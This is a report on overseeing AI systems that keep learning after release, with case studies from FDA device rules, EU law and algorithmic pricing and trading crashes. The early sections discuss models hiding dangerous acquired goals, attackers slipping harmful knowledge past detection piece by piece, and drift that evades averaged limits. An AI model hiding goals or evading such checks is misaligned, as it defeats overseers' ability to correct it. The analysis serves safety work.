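Developers' main defence is *character training*, which gives a model a stable personality and set of values. If the training goes deep enough, neither a badly designed job nor a period of reflection would undo it. A developer could also repeat a little of it every day before the updated model goes back to work. Results from older models are discouraging. Earlier studies that Guo and colleagues cite found that safety training mainly affected the first few words of an answer, and that 100 hostile examples could undo it. Guo and colleagues also tried something similar to daily repetition by mixing 10% safety examples into each round of training. The safety score ended at 64.8, better than 43.6 but far below the original 91.4.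 Character training has probably improved since those models came out, but it is not known whether its effects would survive months of learning on the job.

### Whether anyone would notice

The last premise is that a harmful change could go unnoticed in a system able to do great harm. Usama and Qadir's results show how easily an average score can hide changes. They trained one model, Qwen, on medicine and then tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of its answers changed. Per 10,000 questions, the update corrected about 440 wrong answers, spoiled about 330 right ones and replaced about 220 wrong answers with different wrong ones. A developer who looked only at the score would see a net gain of about 110 correct answers and miss the 330 or so new errors.

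A model could also gain the ability to do great harm after its release. Some developers leave dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, out of a model's training data, but a model that keeps learning could learn it later. An attacker could supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole file of suspicious examples. The model could also learn it by accident, for instance while working in a drug company's laboratory.

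Continual learning might equally make models easier to monitor and correct. Overseers can read an agent's written memory as well as its reasoning on the current task. An honest agent that remembers its past work can explain it better. When a model misbehaves in a new situation, its developer could retrain it at once instead of adding another line to its instructions.

These advantages are real, but most of them depend on memory that people can read, and the most worrying version of the argument concerns models that learn by changing their weights. Even when the memory is text, a reader has to recognise that a note is dangerous. Fast correction also requires someone to notice the fault, and methods that teach a model new skills may not teach it values equally well.

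The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument 24% (0.7⁴). These numbers are invented, but a person can similarly find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely. Even so, 24% would be an alarming chance of catastrophe. Evidence on the third and fourth premises from a highly capable model would change the estimate most. So far, no experiment has shown a frontier model acquiring a dangerous long-term goal through use and keeping it hidden.

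### Limits on drift, with automatic retesting

The Oxford Martin article's proposal to keep a model within a measured distance of its tested version raises the question of what to measure. Total change is a poor choice, because useful learning is also change. Usama and Qadir write the share of all answers that change as

φ = m λ_in + (1 − m) λ

Here m is the share of questions that the update is meant to affect, λ_in is the share of answers to those questions that change, and λ is the share of answers to the other questions that change. One of their updates taught a rule that applied to 8.9% of questions and changed 23.7% of the answers to them. Those changes amount to 2.1% of all answers (0.089 × 0.237), so a 2% limit on total change would have blocked the update even if it had no side effects. They propose limiting λ instead.

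1. Before training, the developer states which questions the update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the statement, so that nobody can alter it later.
2. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same real questions.
3. Software counts the answers outside the stated area that differ. Nobody has to know which answers are right.
4. The new version passes if a statistical test shows that this share is below a limit, such as 5%.

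Most updates trained in the usual way changed too much to pass. Updates passed, with a few hundred to a few thousand questions, when the training also rewarded the model for reproducing its old answers on other topics. This is good evidence that developers can contain an update to a model that makes multiple-choice decisions.

The method failed on open-ended text, which is most of what frontier models produce. Merely processing the same questions in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unmodified model's replies, and no update passed. The method also assumes that the developer can say in advance what the model will learn, as makers of medical devices do when regulators approve a plan of changes beforehand. But a model that learns on the job is valuable partly because it can learn things that nobody could specify in advance.

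Small permitted changes also add up. If each version may answer 5% of outside questions differently from the one before, every answer could have changed after 20 versions without breaking the guarantee. Comparing each version with the original avoids this, and OpenAI's trouble with successive versions of GPT-4o is a reason to do it. An average can also hide a concentrated change. Usama and Qadir found that an update could look well contained overall and still completely rewrite one category of answers. If requests for malware make up 1% of traffic, a model could start granting all of them and stay within a 5% limit.

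Automatic retesting works best where harm is easy to define. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tested a system that does statistical analysis and proposes changes to itself. The procedure freezes each proposed version, tests it on newly simulated data and deploys it only if it passes, which limits the rate of false discoveries over the system's whole life. Because the data is new each time, the system cannot tailor a change to the test. False discoveries are easy to simulate, but nobody knows how to simulate every situation that would reveal a bad goal. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states that no finite set of measures can guarantee that a system keeps abilities nobody measures.

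The Oxford Martin article also suggests *continuous certification*, in which regulators watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that approval of a simple classifier in a stable setting might last for years, while an agent in a changing market might need a new approval within weeks. Under the scheme in *R-BED* (2026), each approval has an expiry date and certain events trigger an earlier review, so that developers need not rerun every test constantly. The scheme's benefit is still a hypothesis. Wilf-Townsend adds that monitoring each person's own version of a model could invade their privacy.

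### Logs, and keeping safety apart from learning

A log of what a model learned would help investigators after an accident. If the model stores what it learns as text, the log contains that text. If it learns by updating its weights, the log can record which conversations it was trained on and when, but not what it learned from them. For a system that trains on billions of tokens, investigators would then have to search an enormous amount of data.

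A more ambitious idea is to build a model with a stable part, which holds its safe behaviour, and a changeable part, which learns. Ordinary neural networks use the same weights for both, but Guo and colleagues approximated the division. They used 500 examples to find the directions of change in the weights that matter most for safe answers, and largely confined later training to other directions. After training the model on each subject, they tested how often it refused harmful requests, and gave it a short round of safety training if the rate had fallen by more than 5% of its original value. The safety score ended at 85.2 instead of 43.6, and the model lost only 1.3 points on its new subjects. The result is impressive for three rounds of training on a small model, but a model that learned daily would go through hundreds of rounds.

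Freezing the stable part does not settle the matter either, since agents with frozen weights became less safe through their own notes.

The Oxford Martin article expresses the hope that *interpretability*, the study of how a model works inside, will eventually allow more direct checks. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, software could check them after every update and might catch a fault before the model's behaviour changed. Current methods mostly describe a model that is not being updated, and the article presents the idea as a gap in research.

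### A ban on closed-loop AI

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, and especially on AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Its terms come from control engineering. An open-loop system carries out a plan without responding to the results, like a toaster on a timer, while a closed-loop system observes the results and adjusts, like a thermostat. The argument for the moratorium is that an open-loop AI needs somebody else to improve it, which gives a person the chance to object. The moratorium would affect work that the largest companies are pursuing, since leading laboratories say that self-improving AI is near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

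The author lists serious problems with the idea of a moratorium. No real system is completely open-loop, and two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when each responds to the other. A language model with frozen weights looks open-loop but can adjust its behaviour through memory. A closed-loop system could be mistaken for an open-loop one until it was too late to control. People will also keep improving open-loop systems, which could become dangerous anyway. The author still guesses that a moratorium would make the world "perhaps" 20% safer, but gives no calculation.

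One commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it gains safety by crippling what AI can do. The author agreed with that description but said governments might choose to give up some capability for a small gain in safety. Another commenter raised a more practical difficulty. Factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and self-driving cars and advanced heating systems depend on similar methods. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting how fast and how far they can adjust. A ban that exempted them would need a comparable limit for frontier models, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure such a limit for open-ended text.

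## Medical devices: how much a learning system may change without new approval

Limiting what a system may learn is easier when the system does one measurable job, as much medical software does. Such software might look for misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays or warn nurses that a patient is getting worse, and doctors can often find out later whether it was right. In April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medical device, published its first proposal for software that changes after approval.

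### Locked or adaptive

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) describe the "update problem" in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*. After finding an algorithm safe and effective, a regulator can authorise only the version it examined or let the maker sell one that keeps learning. A locked version cannot adapt to new conditions, so patients lose much of the benefit of machine learning. But if the algorithm keeps learning, patients may within a year be treated by a version that no regulator has examined. Drugs don't usually raise this problem because a drug's formula does not change on its own after approval.

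The FDA's existing rules favour locked devices. The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker who wants to change a device generally has to submit another application.

Babic and colleagues argued that choosing between locked and adaptive algorithms does not address the central risks, which can also affect locked devices. A hospital's patients can change, for example when it opens a children's ward (*covariate shift*). The connection between symptoms and disease can change too, perhaps because a new variant of a virus causes less fever (*concept drift*). An unstable algorithm can also give very different results for two nearly identical patients. They therefore wanted regulators to concentrate on monitoring devices in use and put less effort into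 approving plans for future changes.

*When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails* (2021), a Harvard Business Review article by the same four authors, extends the question to business in general. A company whose product makes loans or drives cars also has to decide whether to let the product evolve by itself or to lock it and update it periodically. If the company locks it, it must also choose how often to update. Frequent updates keep the product current, but each one could introduce a fault.

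The American Medical Informatics Association also objected that the FDA's proposal assumed "periodic, intentional updates" even for software that learns continuously, according to Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine*. The association worried that doctors would have no practical way to know whether a device suited their own patients.

### Approving the changes in advance

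The FDA went ahead with its plans for future changes, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. A maker can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a new device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes in the plan without another application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, as does the 2025 edition.

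- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data to reduce false alarms. It also states how often it expects to make them, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital will get its own version.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark before it has seen any results.
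- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The maker has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original guards against small declines that add up over successive versions. Most AI devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an earlier device. If that earlier device has since changed under a plan, the new device must generally be at least comparable to the version that the FDA originally authorised.

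These documents are recommendations, and a maker can propose another approach. But a maker who departs from an authorised plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can go to court or have the devices seized.

A person decides whether to release most updates under such plans, so these updates are not continual learning as defined here. The FDA uses the term "continuous learning" for devices whose software installs changes automatically. It is willing to consider plans for these devices, but regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go.

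### Retraining on a new hospital's scans

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that examines chest X-rays and moves those with a probable misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it on new scans and make it work with more types of X-ray machine. The maker wants to raise its *sensitivity*, the share of misplaced tubes it flags.

Suppose that a hospital with a different machine starts to use the program, which then misses many misplaced tubes there. An update would go like this:

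1. The maker collects scans from the new hospital, and radiologists label them by the method in the plan.
2. It sets some patients' scans aside for testing and retrains the model on the rest.
3. It runs the original, current and retrained versions on the reserved scans.
4. If the retrained version meets every criterion in the plan, the maker releases it, updates the instructions and tells users what has changed. If the version fails and the maker cannot resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not release the change.

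The table gives invented results for 400 misplaced tubes, assuming that this is the first update and the current version is therefore the original.

| Where the scans came from | Flagged by the original | Flagged by the retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Existing hospitals (300 tubes) | 270 (90%) | 264 (88%) |
| New hospital (100 tubes) | 70 (70%) | 92 (92%) |
| All hospitals (400 tubes) | 340 (85%) | 356 (89%) |

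Overall sensitivity rises by four points, but the existing hospitals now miss 36 tubes instead of 30. A plan that set only an overall target would allow this version at every hospital. A better plan would also set a minimum sensitivity for each hospital, or let the maker release the new version only where it helps. The FDA allows such local versions if the plan states which local conditions justify them. The plan should also limit false alarms, because a program could reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every scan.

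The number of test scans matters as much as the score. In a test with 400 misplaced tubes, a measured sensitivity of 89% means the true figure is probably between 86% and 92%. With only 100 tubes, the range is about 83% to 95%, so the maker could not rule out that the retrained version is less sensitive than the original, which scored 85%.

This limits how often a device can change. If the hospitals together see 50 misplaced tubes a month, it takes eight months to collect 400 for testing, even if retraining takes an afternoon. The maker could reuse old test scans, but if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test, it may end up fitted to that test. Cursor could release a new Composer every few hours partly because it accepted users' immediate reactions as evidence.

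Other changes need a new application. If the maker trains the program on the same X-rays to find collapsed lungs, it has to apply again, even if the new function is just as accurate. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different method for establishing the right answers. That also requires a new application, because the maker has not followed its protocol.

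One example is a program that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. After retraining, the program can also predict instability before it begins. This could save lives, but the pre-approved plan for changes contained no test for predictions, so the maker cannot advertise the new ability without applying again. Allowing only changes approved in advance blocks unforeseen improvements as well as unforeseen faults, and similar limits on a frontier model would do the same.

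Makers have begun to use these plans on real devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and avoiding false alarms. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the maker had to check that results for subgroups were not meaningfully worse than before. Fibresolve is a locked device, so the update replaced one fixed version with another.

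### Few devices have a plan

The FDA granted 1,614 authorisations for AI-enabled devices between 1995 and June 2026, 977 of them since the start of 2023, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found predetermined change control plans for 43 of them (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

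*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile, because 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 of Dabek and colleagues' total for 2023 and 2025 together. The 168 devices are also well below the average of about 265 a year in their data, so the higher share may come from an incomplete list. On either count, the makers of at least five in six devices still have to apply again for a significant change.

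Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified. One possible reason is that a company writing a plan must decide how to test future improvements before it knows which ones it will want. A company that expects only one major change in three years may find it simpler to apply for approval of that change when it is ready.

It is not clear whether any authorised device retrains its model and installs the result without a person releasing it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes devices on the market as "generally locked", which leaves room for exceptions. Public records don't settle the question, because 28% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined had public descriptions that lacked at least one of four recommended elements, and 10% had descriptions that did not list the planned changes.

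Afdideh and colleagues have built software that shows how decisions about updating a medical model might be automated. They demonstrated it on a model that predicts *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After each round of retraining, the software approved the new version, approved it with conditions, sent it to clinicians for review or rejected it. In one round, the researchers contaminated the training data with records from a different hospital. The new version detected 70.2% of sepsis cases, above the fixed minimum of 66% but more than two points below the original's 72.3%, so the software sent it for review.

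In the next round, however, the software approved a version that detected only 69.7%. The thresholds were illustrative, and the test was meant to try out the procedure, not to treat patients. But a company that lets software approve updates needs to test the approval rules as carefully as the model.

### The European rules

A maker in the European Union must satisfy two laws, the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act. Both require a *conformity assessment*, a check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment whenever a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A system that continues to learn could trigger this requirement repeatedly, so the Act exempts changes that the maker defined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

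This resembles the American plan, but the details are less settled. The Act does not state how precisely a maker must describe the changes, and its concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the device regulation, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. Afdideh and colleagues add that EU law does not yet have an equivalent to the FDA's procedure. The maker of the feeding-tube program might therefore avoid a new assessment under the AI Act but still need one under the device regulation.

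Article 15(4) requires makers to deal with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. Such a loop could arise in sepsis prediction. Suppose a program warns of sepsis in 100 patients, 60 of whom would have developed it. Doctors give antibiotics to all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. Each prevented case looks like a false alarm in the records, which now contain 20 cases of sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms. If the program learns from these records without taking the treatment into account, it will rate such patients as low-risk and stop warning about them.

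The Act also requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. A doctor must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. These powers are of little use against drift, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time may not notice that warnings have become rarer across the hospital. Article 72 addresses this by requiring makers to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime.

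An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### Locked models in changing surroundings

Locking a device prevents it from learning something harmful, but it can still become less accurate as the world changes. Google's flu predictor is an example from public health. It was accurate at first, but by 2013 it predicted twice as much flu as there was, according to CSET's *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*. Google tried several times to fix the model and abandoned it in 2015. The company has released few details, so the exact causes are uncertain, but changes in how people searched seem to have contributed.

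A gradual decline in a medical device's performance is much harder to see than errors in the flu forecasts, which anyone could compare with official case counts. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. If a locked program's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 200 of 1,000 misplaced tubes instead of 100. But each miss would look like an expected occasional error, so no single report would reveal the decline.

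Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's database of adverse-event reports. Their data covered 823 AI devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two reports recorded deaths, with no indication in either case that the device was responsible. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. None of the reports included the location of the event, although a model's performance can depend heavily on the hospital. The lack of reports about nearly all the other devices is therefore poor evidence that they work well.

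This finding supports the earlier argument for monitoring. The United States has a detailed procedure for testing planned changes, but its main system for tracking harm cannot detect a locked device that slowly gets worse. Monitoring cannot replace testing before release, since it finds a fault only after the device has been used on patients. The FDA seems to accept that it needs both. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new ways of evaluating performance in real use among the agency's priorities for 2026, but they had not yet appeared.

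The law already requires European makers to monitor their devices after sale. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* suggests that the maker of a program that detects eye disease could regularly compare the images the program receives with those from its clinical tests, and investigate any marked difference. This gives an early warning because it doesn't require waiting for a confirmed diagnosis.

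Afdideh and colleagues tested a similar method on sepsis records from two hospitals. Their detector compared 34 measurements from a batch of patients with the same measurements from patients at the first hospital. With batches of at least 500 patients, it recognised every batch from the second hospital and raised no false alarms about the first. It was less reliable with smaller batches. A hospital that ran the program on 20 patients a day would need 25 days to collect 500.

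These results are encouraging, but a move from one hospital to another is a larger and more sudden change than most locked devices will undergo. The detector also monitors only the patients' measurements, so if the relationship between those measurements and sepsis changes, it will miss the change. Detecting that requires knowing which patients actually developed sepsis, and treatment can obscure this, as it does in the feedback loop.

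The hospital must also decide what to do after an alarm. Afdideh and colleagues fed the system badly corrupted records in the last round of their demonstration. Retraining on these records cut the new version's sensitivity to 42.8%, and the version already in use failed on them too. A hospital in that position could use neither version, and its staff would have to look for sepsis without the program until someone found the cause.

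## The $23 million book and the 2010 flash crash: fixed rules from different firms

Testing a sepsis program alone on patients' records can reveal a lot about it, but testing a shop's pricing program alone reveals much less, because the prices also depend on what rivals' programs do. In 2010 and 2011, automated rules belonging to different firms helped produce a brief stock-market crash and a $23 million price for a book about flies. Nobody has shown that learning played a part in either, so they are good cases for studying interaction by itself.

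### A book about flies

In an April 2011 blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen described how a member of his laboratory had tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than a million dollars each. Eisen at first suspected a joke, but both sellers of the new copies were large businesses with thousands of recent ratings.

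He kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. On the first day, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The table shows the result of applying the two rules to that day's prices.

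| Step | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| profnath multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 | $2,194,441 | $2,198,178 |
| bordeebook multiplies profnath's price by 1.270589 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| profnath adjusts again | $2,783,493 | $2,788,233 |
| bordeebook adjusts again | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |

The last figure is within a dollar of the price Eisen saw at the end of the second day. Each full round multiplies both prices by

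0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so they rise by almost 27% a round. Ten rounds multiply a price by about 10.8, which takes bordeebook's copy from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Nobody recorded how the spiral began. If bordeebook started from $134.97, the price to which it later returned, the number of rounds needed to reach the peak is

ln(23,698,655.93 ÷ 134.97) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 50.8

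That is 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day. After ten rounds the book would have cost about $1,455, a high but plausible price for a rare book, so a seller glancing at the listing might not have suspected a fault.

More generally, if one seller multiplies its rival's price by *a* and the rival multiplies the result by *b*, repeated rounds make prices grow without limit if *ab* is greater than 1, stay constant if it equals 1, and shrink if it is less than 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the product would have been 0.9966, and 51 rounds would have lowered the price by about 16%.

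Each rule was sensible by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller, so it would ask $99.83 if a rival charged $100. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since it guaranteed that a cheaper copy was always on sale. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book. If somebody ordered it, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and ship it to the customer, and the extra 27% would cover its costs and profit. It could hope to attract buyers at the higher price because it had far more good ratings.

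Both rules made sense only if the other seller's price reflected something real, such as what the book had cost or what a reader would pay, but each seller's price was based only on the other's. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) reports that sellers could also use software to stay $1 below their rivals. If profnath had done that, bordeebook's price would still have risen from any starting point above about $4.70.

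One seller alone could have stopped the price rise by setting a ceiling. If profnath had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's price would have risen no higher than $254.12.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own price to $134.97 in response. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. If both rules had stayed in force, the price cut would only have restarted the spiral, so profnath probably changed its rule as well. The episode did little harm, since a reader could still buy a used copy for $35.54. Eisen and his friends had meanwhile begun to wonder how someone might exploit sellers whose prices were predictable to five digits.

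### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

A year earlier, US share prices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a *futures contract* whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 that day. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if the market falls. These are the main events in New York time.

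- **By 2:30 p.m.** Worries about Greece's debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.
- **2:32.** A mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.
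- **2:41 to 2:44.** *High-frequency traders*, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, had bought some of these contracts and now sold about 2,000 of them. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. The E-mini lost about 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap futures while selling shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The E-mini fell another 1.7%.
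- **2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
- **2:45 to 3:00.** Many individual shares kept falling. Some changed hands for a penny, and others for $100,000.
- **2:51.** The fund's program finished selling, in the middle of the recovery.

By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down. Investors had made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, cancelled all these trades. Sales made at half price in the panic still stood, because a 50% drop was below the cut-off.

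The absurd prices came from *stub quotes*. Some firms had to offer both to buy and to sell a share at all times. When they did not want to trade, they met this requirement by offering to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. Ordinary customers had left instructions to sell at whatever price was available, and once the serious buyers had gone, a penny was the best offer.

### Why a program would sell faster into a falling market

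Linking sales to volume is normally a cautious choice. If few people are trading, the program sells slowly, so it doesn't overwhelm the buyers. Its weakness is that the same contract can change hands many times, and each trade adds to the volume.

Suppose 1,000 contracts trade in one minute and the program sells 90 in response in the next. If fast traders then pass the contracts back and forth until volume reaches 2,000, the program will sell 180, even though no new buyer wants to keep them. If the extra sales then set off more fast trading, each kind of program will cause the other to trade more, in a loop like the one between the booksellers' rules.

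The condition for a spiral is similar. If each contract the program sells adds *k* contracts to the minute's trading, the program will sell another 0.09*k* in the next minute. This effect alone makes its sales grow only if 0.09*k* is greater than 1, which means *k* must be above about 11. The real market was more complicated, because thousands of other accounts were trading for their own reasons.

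The fund had made a similar sale within the previous year, using a combination of manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes in May 2010. A customer who places a large order decides how much human judgment to involve, according to the joint report, and this customer had chosen very little. The New York Times, quoted in the same place, identified the seller as Waddell & Reed and reported that the fund had chosen the settings for its program, a widely used one supplied by Barclays Capital. Waddell & Reed said that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the E-mini that day and hadn't meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

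### The dispute over causes

The day after the joint report's date, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the fund's orders were legitimate and too small to blame for the crash. They made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The program also sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its claim about when the program sold agrees with the official figures, which show that the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

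The comparison with total volume is less convincing. CME Group described the 9% rule as a way to adapt to *liquidity*, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much. But the joint report suggests that high volume is a poor guide to liquidity in a volatile market. The 27,000 contracts that fast traders exchanged in 14 seconds added greatly to volume but did almost nothing to absorb the selling.

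A better comparison uses only investors who meant to keep their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net and the buyers bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. The fund's 35,000 contracts exceeded that gap, so its order was clearly important even though it was a small part of the day's trading. Prices might still have fallen without the program, since its absence would have changed what everybody else did.

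In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They used records of every completed E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They chose the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and measured how each account's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved.

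The relationship was not significantly different while prices were collapsing. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Slower traders with a similar role held at most 1,500 between them, and their behaviour did change in the crash. The two groups combined never held as many as 6,000, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 unless long-term buyers took the contracts from them.

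This finding shows that the fast traders did nothing abnormal, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. They sold their 2,000 contracts just as the market was running out of buyers, and the price fell sharply while they did so. Selling quickly after buying causes little trouble on an ordinary day, when other buyers are waiting. Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim that the selling caused the price changes, or the reverse. Their work is also not a fully independent check on the official account, which drew on an early version of it.

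Five years after the crash, US authorities named another possible contributor, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. His program typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each at a slightly different price. Other traders and their programs would respond to the apparent heavy selling by lowering their own prices. Eisen had imagined this kind of opportunity, in which one person profits from the predictable reactions of other people's software.

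In November 2016 a court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including the day of the crash. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and in 2020 a judge gave him a light sentence of a year's home detention because he had helped catch other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

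That caution is justified. The British judge in Sarao's extradition case doubted that he had played the alleged role in the crash, and noted that the day of the crash was only one of 400 trading days covered by the American charges (Fortune, 2016). If similar spoofing on hundreds of other days produced no crash, it cannot have been enough by itself, though it could still have made the crash worse by scaring off buyers.

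The competing explanations are easier to reconcile than headlines suggested. In *Crash Cart* (2010), written when the joint report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said "there was no one culprit" and blamed nervous markets and vanishing buyers as well as the big sale. A nervous market, a large seller that followed volume, fast traders with little capacity to hold contracts and perhaps a spoofer could together have caused a crash that none of them would have caused on a calm day. The evidence is not good enough to say how far prices would have fallen if any one of them had been missing.

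### When a pause helps

The exchange's safeguard was designed for *stop orders*, instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points in either direction, the exchange's computer stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts.

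CME Group credited the pause with giving buyers time to come back. The timing fits, since the E-mini had lost 1.7% in the previous 15 seconds and steadied as soon as trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling for another five minutes while the price rose, so its sales were not enough to push the market down once buyers returned. Still, this is one episode, and some buyers might have returned at those prices without a pause.

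Pauses did harm in the stock market on the same afternoon. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data was wrong or a disaster had happened. This was prudent for each firm, but when many of them stopped at about the same time, hardly any buyers were left, and shares fell further even though the E-mini was already recovering. An exchange's pause avoids this by stopping sellers along with buyers.

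CME Group therefore urged regulators to adopt the same price limits and pauses across all share and futures markets, and to abolish stub quotes. The SEC had already announced automatic trading halts (*circuit breakers*) for each share in the S&P 500. In 2013 American exchanges began replacing these with price bands. For most large companies, nobody can trade a share more than 5% above or below its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The bands prevent the kind of penny trades that exchanges had to cancel after the 2010 crash.

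A separate circuit breaker covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls by 7% from the previous day's close, all trading in US shares stops for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it again. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

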